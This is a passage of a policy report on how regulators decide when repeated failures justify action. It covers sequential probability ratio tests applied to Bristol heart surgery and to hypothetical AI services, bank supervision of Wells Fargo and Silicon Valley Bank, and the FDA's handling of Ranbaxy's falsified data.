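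The excess deaths were in open-heart operations. The BRI Inquiry's statisticians found no consistent excess in closed operations, which do not need a heart-lung machine. The figures were therefore much stronger evidence for stopping open-heart surgery than for closing the whole unit.

### Who knew

In October 1986 Andrew Henderson, a professor in Wales, wrote that people regarded Bristol's heart surgery for children as "at the bottom of the UK league for quality". Norman Halliday, medical secretary of the government's advisory group on specialist centres, later said he could not take this further because Henderson had attached no evidence. In 1992 a colleague passed Halliday Bristol's death rates. Halliday told the inquiry that figures in isolation were of no particular value, and that nobody had told him they showed a problem.

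Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist who joined the hospital in 1988, spent six years trying to get someone to act. In August 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance, that the hospital's mortality among babies was one of the highest in the country. The letter also discussed the hospital's application for self-governing status, and Roylance took that to be its subject. Senior colleagues advised Bolsin to keep records. In 1992 he and another doctor began tabulating results for 233 children, but some of the figures he showed colleagues contained an error. One clinical director did not take the data to the surgeons because nobody had verified them. In July 1994 Peter Doyle, a Department of Health official, received an envelope of Bolsin's data. He filed it without looking at the data, but wrote to the hospital asking for reassurance.

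On 11 January 1995 nine clinicians met to discuss whether to go ahead with an operation on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday. They agreed that there was no clinical reason to stop, because the surgeon's results for that operation in children past the newborn stage were "within the acceptable range". Bolsin opposed going ahead, but for other reasons. Joshua had the operation the next day and died after it.

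No authority had set an acceptable range. The BRI Inquiry concluded that Bristol was "awash with data", enough from the late 1980s to raise questions about mortality. But the advisory group thought that the health authorities or the Royal College of Surgeons were monitoring quality, while the college thought that the advisory group or the hospital was. The inquiry conceded that its verdict on the service relied partly on hindsight. Clinicians at the time expected results to improve with practice. Unless someone sets a limit in advance, clinicians can use that expectation to excuse any number of deaths.

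### The sequential probability ratio test

The hospital could have compared its death rate with the national one after every operation and stopped once the difference was statistically significant. But a unit that repeats an ordinary significance test indefinitely will eventually fail it even if nothing is wrong, as Poloniecki, Sismanidis and colleagues explain in *Retrospective cohort study of false alarm rates* (2004). A hospital can avoid this problem by fixing the sample size in advance, as food inspectors have done with meat, but then it has to wait until the sample is complete for an answer.

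The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, allows a check after every case. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applied it to Bristol. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, suppose that a company's AI service advises people on drug doses, that all its users face the same risk, and that a failure means recommending a dangerous dose.

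The regulator starts with two hypotheses. The first is that the service fails at an acceptable rate, here one failure per million sessions. The second is that it fails at an unacceptable rate, here two per million. The regulator also chooses two error rates, both 1 per cent here. The first, α, is the chance of signalling against a service that fails at the acceptable rate. The second, β, is the chance of clearing a service that fails at the unacceptable rate.

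The regulator then keeps a running score. It is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record would be at the unacceptable rate than at the acceptable one. If failures are independent, *k* failures in *t* million sessions give

score = *k* × ln 2 − *t*.

Each failure adds ln 2, or 0.693, because a failure is twice as probable at a rate of two per million sessions as at one per million. Every million sessions subtracts 1, because a long run without failures is more probable at the lower rate.

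*The Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Lauritzen, 2004) sets out three choices for the regulator after each observation. If the score rises above ln((1 − β)/α), the regulator decides that the rate is unacceptable. If the score falls below ln(β/(1 − α)), the regulator decides that the rate is acceptable. Otherwise the regulator keeps counting. With both error rates, α and β, at 1 per cent, the upper boundary is ln 99, about 4.6, and the lower one is about −4.6.

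The upper boundary, ln 99, follows from the definition of the score. A record that just reaches it is 99 times as probable at the unacceptable rate as at the acceptable one, so services with the unacceptable rate reach the boundary 99 times as often, which is the ratio the regulator asked for (99 per cent to 1 per cent). Lauritzen notes that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average.

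If the dosing service has 14 failures in 5 million sessions, its score is 14 × 0.693 − 5, or 4.70, which is high enough to give the regulator a signal. With eight failures, its score is 0.55, which is too low to signal a problem but too high to clear the service. The number of failures that makes a pattern therefore grows with the number of sessions, from nine in the first million to 14 in five million and 22 in ten million.

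The test is slow when the two rates are close. A service that fails twice per million sessions gains only 0.386 points per million sessions on average, so it reaches the boundary after about 12 million sessions and 24 failures. A service that fails ten times per million would usually reach it within the first million.

The score also depends on which unacceptable rate the regulator chooses. The prescription service described earlier had four failures in 400,000 renewals, or ten per million. With the rates above, it would score 2.37, well short of a signal. If the regulator had set the unacceptable rate at ten per million, each failure would add ln 10 (2.30) and each million renewals would subtract 9, so the same record would score 5.6, enough for a signal. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) avoids picking a single unacceptable rate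 by averaging the likelihood ratio over many.

### Adjusting for patients' risk

A surgeon who operates on the sickest patients will lose more of them. Risk adjustment accounts for this by estimating each patient's chance of death, *p*, before the operation. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives a formula for updating the score when the unacceptable hypothesis is that the odds of death are *R* times what they should be. A death adds ln(*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)) to the score, and a survival adds ln(1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)), which is negative.

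With *R* = 2, the death of a patient with a 5 per cent risk of dying adds 0.64 to the score, while the death of a patient with a 50 per cent risk adds only 0.29. Survival subtracts 0.05 for the first patient and 0.41 for the second. A surgeon who accepts a very sick child is therefore penalised only a little if the child dies and gains a good deal if the child lives.

An AI developer could ask for the same allowance by arguing that its users ask harder questions. That is fair if someone rates the difficulty of each session before knowing how it turned out, because a developer that rates difficulty after a failure can explain away almost anything.

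### When the test would have signalled

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test, with what they call reasonable boundaries, could have raised an alarm at Bristol after publication of the 1991 national register of heart surgery. The score is cumulative, so the good results of 1990 would have lowered it without cancelling out the bad years before. They also applied the test to a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant departure from expected performance.

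The researchers also applied the test to Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner who murdered at least 215 patients, most of them older women, before his arrest in 1998. The test would have raised an alarm in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with. The earlier alarm would have followed 40 deaths among older women, according to Spiegelhalter (2019) in *Learning from Data*. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) points out that nobody had collected mortality rates for individual general practitioners, so the test could not have been used at the time.

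In both cases, researchers already knew the answer. Matheny, Normand and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, ran a broader check on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts. The state had labelled hospitals as having unusually high mortality five times in 83 hospital-years. The test caught all five and raised one further alarm. Because the state's label was also a statistical judgement, the result shows that the two methods agree but doesn't establish that care was bad in those years. The practical advantage of the test is speed. One of the hospitals was an outlier for several years running before it temporarily suspended its heart surgery programme, and the public did not learn of the first year's result until at least two years after the hospital collected the data.

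### How the assumptions change the answer

The dosing service's signal at 14 failures depends on several things that the company could dispute.

| Record or assumption | Score | Signal at 4.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 independent failures in 5 million sessions | 4.70 | Yes |
| Ten of the 14 come from one fault and count once | −1.53 | No |
| The company reports only ten of the 14 | 1.93 | No |
| The acceptable rate is two per million and the unacceptable rate is four | −0.30 | No |

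Failures in software often share a cause. One faulty update can produce ten dangerous doses in an afternoon, and adding ln 2 for each overstates the evidence about the service's usual rate. Suppose a service averages one failure per million sessions, which is acceptable, but its failures always arrive in batches of five. Its chance of a false alarm is then about 22 per cent instead of 1 per cent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves that false alarms stay under control even without strict independence, as long as the chance of failure in each task, given everything that has happened before, never exceeds the reference rate. An undiscovered fault breaks that condition because it raises the risk in every session while it lasts.

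If the regulator keeps the same rates, counting each fault once understates the harm, since ten people received dangerous doses. It would be better to keep separate scores for faults and harmed users, each with its own acceptable rate. A single fault that harms many people may also justify action without evidence of a pattern, much as one act of gross negligence justifies action against a doctor.

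Unreported failures are a more serious weakness because they bias the score in the company's favour. If a service fails at the unacceptable rate but the company reports only half the failures, its record will look the same as an acceptable service's, and the regulator will clear it 99 times in 100. An honest company that looks hard for its own failures will seem worse than a careless one. The company usually supplies the session count as well. If it padded the total from 5 million to 8 million with trivial sessions, 14 failures would score only 1.70.

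The Shipman analysis avoided much of this by counting all deaths rather than suspicious ones, since a doctor can misstate the cause of a death more easily than he can conceal the death. An AI regulator could check a random sample of sessions itself. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a method that combines a small set of correct labels with many machine-made labels to detect a harmful change while limiting false alarms. But at two failures per million, a sample of 100,000 sessions would probably contain none. For failures this rare, the regulator needs reports from hospitals, users and others outside the company.

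The acceptable rate is often open to dispute as well. In 2000 St George's Hospital in London suspended heart transplants because of concern that more patients were dying than before. Newspapers reported particular concern about a death rate of 80 per cent in the last ten cases. Poloniecki and colleagues applied seven tests to all 371 transplants in the programme. They used 15 per cent as the benchmark for deaths within 30 days because the true national average was not available. The estimates they found of that average ranged from 9 to 12.3 per cent. At the end of the series, three of the tests indicated too many deaths and four did not. They counted five deaths within 30 days among the last ten patients, not eight, and presumed that the newspapers' figure was based on a different survival period or ordering of cases.

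They also warn that nobody can calculate the false alarm rate of a test chosen after the bad results have come in. The regulator of the prescription service would make this mistake if it saw four failures and then picked ten per million as the unacceptable rate. A newer method, described in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), lets an auditor decide during the audit which group of cases to examine next and when to stop. The auditor must still make each choice before seeing the results it covers, so the failures that prompted the audit cannot count towards its conclusion.

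### Testing many operators at once

A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is unlikely to flag any one acceptable service, but a regulator that tests 1,000 of them should expect about ten false alarms. The services may also differ in ways the test does not account for, which would add more.

After Shipman's conviction, a team at Imperial College London ran a similar cumulative test on 1,009 general practitioners. Spiegelhalter and Best report that it flagged 12 of them, including Shipman. Investigators found that many of the deaths among the other 11 doctors' patients had been in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. At the same frequency, monitoring all 27,000 general practitioners in England and Wales would flag about 300 innocent doctors. The number could be higher, since *Routine mortality monitoring for detecting mass murder in UK general practice* (Guthrie, Love and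 colleagues, 2008) gives the share that the pilot flagged as 3.3 per cent.

A higher boundary reduces false alarms but delays true ones. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 acceptable dosing services near 1 per cent, the regulator would need an α of one in 100,000 for each service, which raises the boundary to 11.5. A service that fails twice per million sessions would then trigger an alarm after about 30 million sessions instead of 12 million, and about 36 more people would receive dangerous doses before it did.

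The alternative is to accept false alarms and investigate them. England has had a system of hospital mortality alerts since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes it as covering 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, or more than 16,000 possible charts. At a 1 per cent error rate, about 165 of these charts would raise false alarms. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* reports that the alerts played a critical part in detecting problems at Mid Staffordshire, a trust whose failings led to a public inquiry.

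### What a signal can justify

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a service is unsafe are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds the regulator would have given before seeing the record. A score of 4.6 therefore does not mean that the service is 99 per cent likely to be unsafe. If one in 100 comparable services fails at the unacceptable rate, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and a score of 4.6 raises them to even. That is a probability of 50 per cent, just short of a preponderance of the evidence. If one in ten fails at that rate, the same score gives about 92 per cent, which would probably pass as clear and convincing.

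Even then, the regulator has shown only that the rate is too high, not that incapacity is the cause. A report for the Royal Statistical Society (2022) on suspected murders by medical staff advises investigators to consider whether the deaths could have another cause before asking who is to blame. Spiegelhalter and Best likewise call such tests a "screening tool" for directing further investigation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* goes further and treats the signal itself as revocation, which permanently ends an AI agent's run. That may be reasonable for one run of a program that the operator can replace, but if a company lost its permission to deploy this way, no one would have a chance to look first for another explanation like the care homes.

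A signal can, however, justify an inquiry and perhaps a restriction while the inquiry lasts. The day Joshua Loveday died, Doyle wrote that further heart surgery on infants at Bristol would be "extremely inadvisable". Other hospitals could take urgent cases, so a pause would have done patients relatively little harm. Two outside specialists visited on 10 February 1995 and reported by March. Their data were weak, but they found a problem with results. In their first draft, they placed one surgeon among the higher-risk surgeons and wrote that the other, who had operated on Joshua, compared favourably with the best in the country. That second surgeon had earlier given up the same operation on newborns after a series of deaths. The hospital agreed that complex cases would wait for a newly appointed surgeon or, if urgent, go elsewhere.

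## Bank supervisors: Wells Fargo's growth limit and Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

Federal or state examiners regularly inspect every insured American bank, whereas at Bristol nobody clearly had the job of watching the death rate. Examiners can demand almost any record and recommend anything from a private letter to closure. Bank supervision therefore shows what an authority does when it has both the evidence and the power to act. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, capped the size of Wells Fargo for more than seven years after the bank mistreated its customers. It also let Silicon Valley Bank operate with 31 unresolved findings until the bank collapsed in March 2023.

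The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks and insures deposits.

### From a private finding to closure

Supervisors usually start with a mild measure and move to harsher ones if the bank does not respond. Under the OCC's manual for examiners, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), a bank generally gets a chance to fix a problem before each escalation. Examiners should use the least intervention reasonably necessary, but the OCC may skip steps when circumstances warrant. The table lists the main steps for a national bank.

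| Step | What it requires | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | A weakness too slight for the next step; the bank need not act on it | No |
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Imprudent conduct that has done the bank material financial harm or could reasonably be expected to, or a substantive violation of banking law | No |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually, failure to correct an MRA about financial harm in time | No |
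| Cease-and-desist order, which can limit growth or activities | An "unsafe or unsound practice", a substantive violation of law, or a breach of an earlier order | Yes |
| Removal of a manager | Misconduct that costs the bank money, endangers depositors or enriches the manager, and that involves dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety | Yes |
| Receivership, in which the FDIC takes over the bank and sells it or winds it up | Equity of 2 per cent of assets or less, wilful violation of a cease-and-desist order, or another statutory ground | Yes |
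| Loss of deposit insurance | An FDIC finding of unsafe or unsound practices, or another statutory ground | Yes |

An MRA goes to the bank's board, which must correct the problem. A memorandum of understanding is a written agreement that is not legally binding, though breaking it is strong evidence that the bank needs a formal order. If a bank does not consent to a cease-and-desist order, the OCC must serve charges and hold a hearing before an administrative law judge, and the bank can appeal the final decision in court. The OCC can issue a temporary order before the hearing if waiting would probably make the bank insolvent or otherwise hurt its depositors.

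Supervisors keep the lower steps secret, and a bank may not reveal them. The usual reason is that news of a finding could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and cause a bank that might have recovered to fail. That reason hardly applies to the prescription service in the first section, because patients who learned of its four dangerous renewals could go back to a doctor without making the service less safe. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a supervisor is acting too slowly.

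### Why the Federal Reserve capped total assets

Under pressure to meet sales targets, Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. On 2 February 2018 the bank's parent company consented to a cease-and-desist order from the Federal Reserve. In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed a strategy of growth without proper control of the risks. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the Federal Reserve also noted earlier orders against the bank by another regulator, the OCC, and was dissatisfied with the bank's poor record of fixing problems. The pattern therefore included the bank's failure to correct problems it already knew about, as well as the abuses.

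Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors within the year. It also could not grow its assets beyond their level at the end of 2017, which Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018) puts at $1.95 trillion. It could still take deposits and make loans. UPI (2018) reported that Janet Yellen, who chaired the Federal Reserve, said the bank would "not expand until it is able to do so safely".

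A cap on the whole company suited the failures the Federal Reserve had found. Closing only the branch business that opened the false accounts would have left the same directors and risk managers in charge of mortgages and car loans. Closing the bank would have hurt the customers the order was meant to protect. The cap put most of the cost on shareholders, and it became stricter each year because competitors could grow and inflation reduced the real value of the $1.95 trillion limit.

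Wells Fargo's asset cap gave customers little direct protection. A false account holds almost no money, so staff could have opened thousands more without bringing the bank near its limit. A limit on a bank's assets works mainly by putting pressure on its managers, unlike a limit on the number of robotaxis in a fleet, which reduces the trips on which they can fail.

### Patience or drift

Wells Fargo (2018) promised to send the Federal Reserve, within 60 days, plans to improve its board's oversight and its control of compliance and operational risk. Outside reviewers would then check whether the bank had carried them out. According to *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the growth limit would stay until the first review satisfied both the regional Reserve Bank and the Federal Reserve's head of supervision.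 The order required that review by 30 September 2018, and the bank said it was confident it would meet the requirements.

The cap lasted until 3 June 2025. Before lifting it, the Federal Reserve examined the bank's remediation and the outside assessments, and did its own assessment of the company's governance and risk management, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025). The Federal Reserve kept the rest of the order in force until March 2026. It reported that by then the bank had completed a second outside review and had shown that the improvements were effective (Federal Reserve, 2026).

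Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, describing the outcome as "successful remediation to the required standard." He credited the bank's management, its board and strict supervision. There is a good case for calling the Federal Reserve patient, since it refused to accept plans as proof of repair but let the bank serve its existing customers while it did the work. A suspension of that length would have put most companies out of business.

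The Federal Reserve's order capping Wells Fargo's growth set a condition for lifting the cap but no date after which a harsher step would follow. Customers also continued to suffer while the cap was in force. In December 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mismanaged car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts, and some of that mismanagement had happened after the cap began. If the bank's controls were too weak in 2022 for it to grow, they were also too weak to protect its existing customers. The Federal Reserve was probably right to keep the cap for as long as it did, but wrong to let the original deadline pass without publicly setting another or saying what would follow if the bank missed it.

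### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 findings

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and relied on deposits above the insurance limit. It did not prepare properly for rising interest rates, which reduced the value of its bonds. Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* notes that supervisors had failed to identify and address weaknesses that arose as the bank grew rapidly. In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed on 10 March.

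The Federal Reserve (2023) published its own review seven weeks later, under Barr's direction. The Fed blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was or done enough to make it fix the problems they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed*. Yet for much of the time supervisors had rated its management "satisfactory" and its liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) "strong".

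The comparison with peers matters because every large bank has some open findings. But a count of findings is weak evidence. The bank had grown into a category that receives closer supervision, which produces more findings. Examiners may also leave a finding open after the bank has fixed the problem. The OCC and the FDIC write in the Federal Register (2026) that their examiners often did this to see whether the fix would last. If Federal Reserve examiners did the same, some of the 31 findings may have concerned problems the bank had already fixed.

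Six of Silicon Valley Bank's open findings, from November 2021, concerned its planning for a shortage of cash, a problem close to the one that destroyed it sixteen months later. Supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding in 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed.

Supervisors were slow to act partly because they thought they needed more proof. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* highlights the review's conclusion that a shift in supervisory policy had impeded effective supervision. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion, so they gathered more evidence and consulted more people before acting. No formal policy required this, and the supervisors, like the Texas Medical Board in the Duntsch case, seem to have applied a stricter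 standard than the written rules did.

Waiting for more evidence would have made sense if that evidence could have changed the decision. By 2022 the supervisors knew that the bank's planning was poor, and anyone could see that interest rates were rising. A memorandum of understanding would have done the bank little harm if the supervisors had turned out to be wrong. Depositors could not respond to the findings either, because they were confidential until the Federal Reserve released the records with its review, after the bank had failed. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later recommended that supervisors assess both future risks and current financial indicators.

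### A ratio that compels action

Congress had tried to solve the problem of hesitant supervisors in 1991, after many insolvent savings institutions had stayed open for years at growing public expense. The system it created, called prompt corrective action, imposes restrictions when a bank's capital ratios fall below set thresholds. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. The table uses the leverage ratio, which is core capital as a share of total assets, but falling below the threshold on any of several other ratios has the same effect. The consequences come from the OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023), an earlier edition of its manual.

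| Category | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Adequately capitalised | 4 per cent to just under 5 | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4 per cent | Limits on growth, acquisitions, new branches and new lines of business; a plan to restore capital, due within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3 per cent | Limits on executive pay, and at least one further measure, such as raising capital, cutting activities or replacing managers |
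| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2 per cent of assets or less | Receivership or a similar takeover within 90 days, unless the OCC and FDIC agree that another course would cost the insurance fund less |

Once the supervisor establishes a number, many of the restrictions apply automatically. It does not have to prove that the managers were careless or that customers suffered. The bank also knows in advance what will happen and when.

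The weakness of the automatic system is that a bank's capital often falls late. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised at the end of 2022 because it did not have to subtract most of the fall in its bonds' value from its capital. The system therefore never restrained it. A regulator of the prescription service could similarly set a failure rate that triggers a restriction, but the restriction would also come late if dangerous renewals were discovered only months afterwards.

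The other threshold in banking law, the "unsafe or unsound practice", relies on judgement and can apply much earlier. Congress did not define the phrase, and many courts have used a description that John Horne, then a federal regulator, gave Congress in 1966. He described conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" whose "possible consequences", if it continued, would be abnormal risk, loss or damage. Under that test, a supervisor could act against a bank that had healthy capital but a bad plan for withdrawals. Supervisors had to choose to use the test, however, and they did not do so in time at Silicon Valley Bank.

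### The policy on persistent weaknesses

In May 2023 the OCC (2023) announced a policy that combined fixed tests with judgement. It was meant mainly for large or complex banks, and it appeared as an appendix to the 2023 manual. A bank could show "persistent weaknesses" in any of three ways:

- For more than three years, its overall or management rating was 3 or worse on a scale where 5 is the worst, or it had at least three poor assessments of how it managed risk.
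- It failed to carry out all the corrections in a formal order in a timely manner.
- It had several enforcement actions begun or outstanding within a three-year period.

If the weaknesses had lasted, recurred or grown over a prolonged period, the OCC presumed that it should take further, increasingly severe action. It could first limit the bank's growth, business activities or dividends, or make it hold more capital. If the bank still did not improve, the OCC would consider making it shrink, sell businesses or leave some markets.

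This definition of a pattern is useful beyond banking because it focuses on failure to fix known weaknesses. A supervisor only had to show that the bank had known about a weakness, had been given time to correct it and had not done so. It did not have to wait for new harm or work out whether three incidents were independent. Wells Fargo's national bank, which had several OCC orders against it, would very likely have met the third test years before 2023. The policy also supplied the harsher steps that were missing from the Federal Reserve's order. But it created only a presumption, and the OCC kept its discretion at every stage.

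The policy lasted a little over three years. On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) deleted the appendix and rescinded the bulletin that had introduced it. The previous manual also contained a general presumption in favour of a formal order when a bank failed to correct its MRAs. Under the new one, a memorandum of understanding "may be appropriate" for some uncorrected MRAs. The OCC will also end an order once the bank is in "substantial compliance", even if minor requirements remain unmet. Examiners checking a repair must rely substantially on the bank's internal auditors if they have rated those auditors satisfactory, which is a much weaker check than the independent reviews Wells Fargo had to pass.

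### From possible harm to likely harm

The OCC rewrote its manual to match a new rule. The OCC and the FDIC proposed the first regulatory definition of an unsafe or unsound practice in October 2025, received 36 comments, and adopted the final rule on 27 August 2026. It took effect on 2 November. The definition still requires conduct to be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The conduct must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, be *likely* to do so if it continues, or be likely to present a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. Horne had required only that abnormal risk or loss be possible.

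The agencies asked whether "likely" should mean a particular probability, such as 10 or 51 per cent, but decided against a number because they thought nobody could measure the chance of a future loss so precisely. They also refused to write a burden of proof into the rule, and instead required examiners to use "objective facts and sound reasoning". A speculative danger is therefore not enough, but banks still do not know how probable the harm must be.

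Supporters of the rule argued that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork and other matters that did not threaten a bank's finances. One said that secret instructions to individual banks had been replacing rules made in public. Others expected a clear standard to help banks appeal findings. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, called the changes part of a "return to risk-based supervision" (OCC, 2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank, described the rule as a response to examiners' excessive discretion.

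Critics replied that a supervisor who waits until serious harm is likely will often be too late to prevent it. They also argued that weak policies and procedures can give early warning of financial trouble, and that the rule would hinder action against unlikely but severe dangers. The agencies answered that the claim about early warnings did not match their experience. On timing, they pointed to the lower standard for an MRA, which requires only that harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They wrote that a steep rise in interest rates was foreseeable throughout 2022, so examiners could have issued an MRA to Silicon Valley Bank.

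The critics have the better argument. Silicon Valley Bank already had plenty of findings, but its supervisors did not enforce them. Under the final rule, failure to correct an MRA is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice, so a bank that ignores one has less reason to expect a formal order. A 20 per cent chance that rising rates will destroy a bank is probably not "likely" harm, yet the inequality in the first section would justify an order to reduce the risk, because the order would cost little compared with the expected harm. Supporters have a fair point, though, that a supervisor with 31 findings to follow up may neglect the few that matter most.

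The rule would also make it harder to treat conduct like Wells Fargo's as an unsafe or unsound practice, since false accounts can harm millions of customers without materially weakening so large a bank. Supervisors could still issue an order over the legal violations. The Federal Reserve, which imposed the cap, did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

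The agencies also intend to issue MRAs for violations of law only when the violations are "substantive", which includes repeated or ongoing ones. They judge whether violations form a pattern by their number and duration, but set no minimum number and do not mention exposure. A single violation can be substantive if it does more than minimal harm to customers or to the bank's finances, requires more than minimal repayment, or involves self-dealing by insiders. For unsafe practices, the agencies called the difference between one act and a pattern "generally an academic question", because one event can easily be described as several. That is reasonable when the issue is the size of a loss, but less convincing when the issue is incapacity, because repetition after an attempted repair is often the best evidence of it.

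The agencies made one exception, dropping the part of the proposal that would have applied the new definition to individual bankers as well as banks. They did so because one person's misconduct rarely threatens the finances of a large bank. Under the proposal, someone who made reckless loans there could have escaped any penalty, moved to a smaller bank and done it again, much as Duntsch moved between hospitals.

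The OCC expects the changes to save banks more than $100 million a year, mainly because it will issue fewer MRAs. It concedes that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and in extreme cases contribute to a bank's failure, but it considers this unlikely. Because MRAs are still confidential, outsiders will find it hard to check that prediction unless a bank fails and its supervisor publishes the file.

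## Drug regulators: Ranbaxy's false data and the withdrawal of Makena

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, judges most drugs from test results that their makers send in, whereas bank examiners can read a bank's own books. *Dirty medicine*, by the journalist Eban (2013), quotes Gary Buehler, who ran the agency's generic drugs office for ten years, as saying, "We depend on that information to be truthful." If a company falsifies its results, the regulator cannot count the company's failures, so a statistical test like the one for Bristol's heart surgeons is useless. The FDA has had a policy for this problem since 1991 and applied it to the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy in 2009. It uses a much slower procedure to withdraw a single drug whose maker has not lied, as it did with Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth.

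### The generic drug scandal

In July 1988 a congressional subcommittee began investigating makers of generic drugs. According to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), four agency employees had accepted illegal payments, and by 1991 investigators had found that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. Every company that had paid an FDA employee had also submitted fraudulent data. In most cases where investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one of a firm's applications, they later found more in others, so a false statement about one drug was good evidence that the firm's other applications were unreliable too.

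The policy that followed, now called the Application Integrity Policy, lets the FDA act on that inference. It applies when a "pattern or practice" of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about whether data are reliable. The agency then pauses its scientific review of the affected applications while it investigates whether the data are genuine, a step called a validity assessment. It approves nothing that depends on the questionable data until the firm has resolved the doubts.

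A pattern is easy to establish because the *Application Integrity Policy*, the FDA's instructions to staff, defines one as more than one instance of errors or acts involving matters important to the evaluation of an application. A "practice" can be a single act. In 1991, companies asked the FDA to require proof of intent to deceive, but it refused because careless errors can make data as unreliable as fraud does. If the problem is confined to one application, reviewers normally reject that application. They use the policy when the problem seems to affect the whole firm, for example because its staff are badly trained or repeatedly ignore its procedures.

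The definition does not adjust for the size of an application, so two errors could meet it even if they are a trivial share of a large one. This low threshold is reasonable as long as the resulting delay does not last for years, because the delay is the only immediate consequence and the firm holds the original records that could clear it.

### Who must prove that the data are genuine

A company seeking approval must always show that its drug is safe and effective, but reviewers ordinarily assume that its data are real. Once the FDA applies the policy, the company must establish that the data are real before reviewers consider what they show.

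This is fair, since the company created the doubt and is best able to remove it. If the prescription service in the first section had deleted some dangerous renewals from its logs, its reported rate of four in 400,000 would be unreliable, and the regulator could hardly work out the true rate from records the company had corrupted. California's vehicle regulator later faced a similar difficulty when the robotaxi company Cruise gave it an incomplete account of a crash.

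Companies objected that an indefinite halt amounted to debarment, a ban on seeking approvals that Congress did not authorise until 1992. The FDA replied that it did not have to hold a hearing first, because a halt affected only the timing of a decision and was not a sanction. The companies had a point, because generic drugs earn most when they reach the market early and the policy sets no date by which a halt must end.

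The burden shifts much less for drugs already on sale. The FDA still has to give notice and offer a hearing if it wants to withdraw an approval and the company resists. It can ask for a recall in the meantime. It can also keep reviewing an application covered by the policy when patients badly need the drug, for example because no other company makes it.

A company that discovers its own fraud has little reason to report it if it thinks the FDA will never find out. This objection dates from 1991 and is still hard to answer. The agency agreed that the problem mattered but left it to its policies on civil and criminal penalties.

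### The whistleblower and the refrigerators

Eban traces the Ranbaxy case to August 2004. The World Health Organization had found what looked like fabricated results at a laboratory that tested the company's AIDS drugs. Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an engineer on his staff, Dinesh Thakur, to check the company's data. Thakur's team found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Kumar told a committee of the board that the company had fabricated some of the data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed taking the compromised drugs off the market and repeating the tests. The directors did not support him, and he resigned within two days. Thakur left the following April.

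In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA. Ten days after a conference call with him, the agency announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. An official said that the decision predated Thakur's complaint and that only proof of fraud could reverse it. The FDA found Thakur credible, and in October its staff requested urgent inspections, but the agency gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as it usually did for foreign plants.

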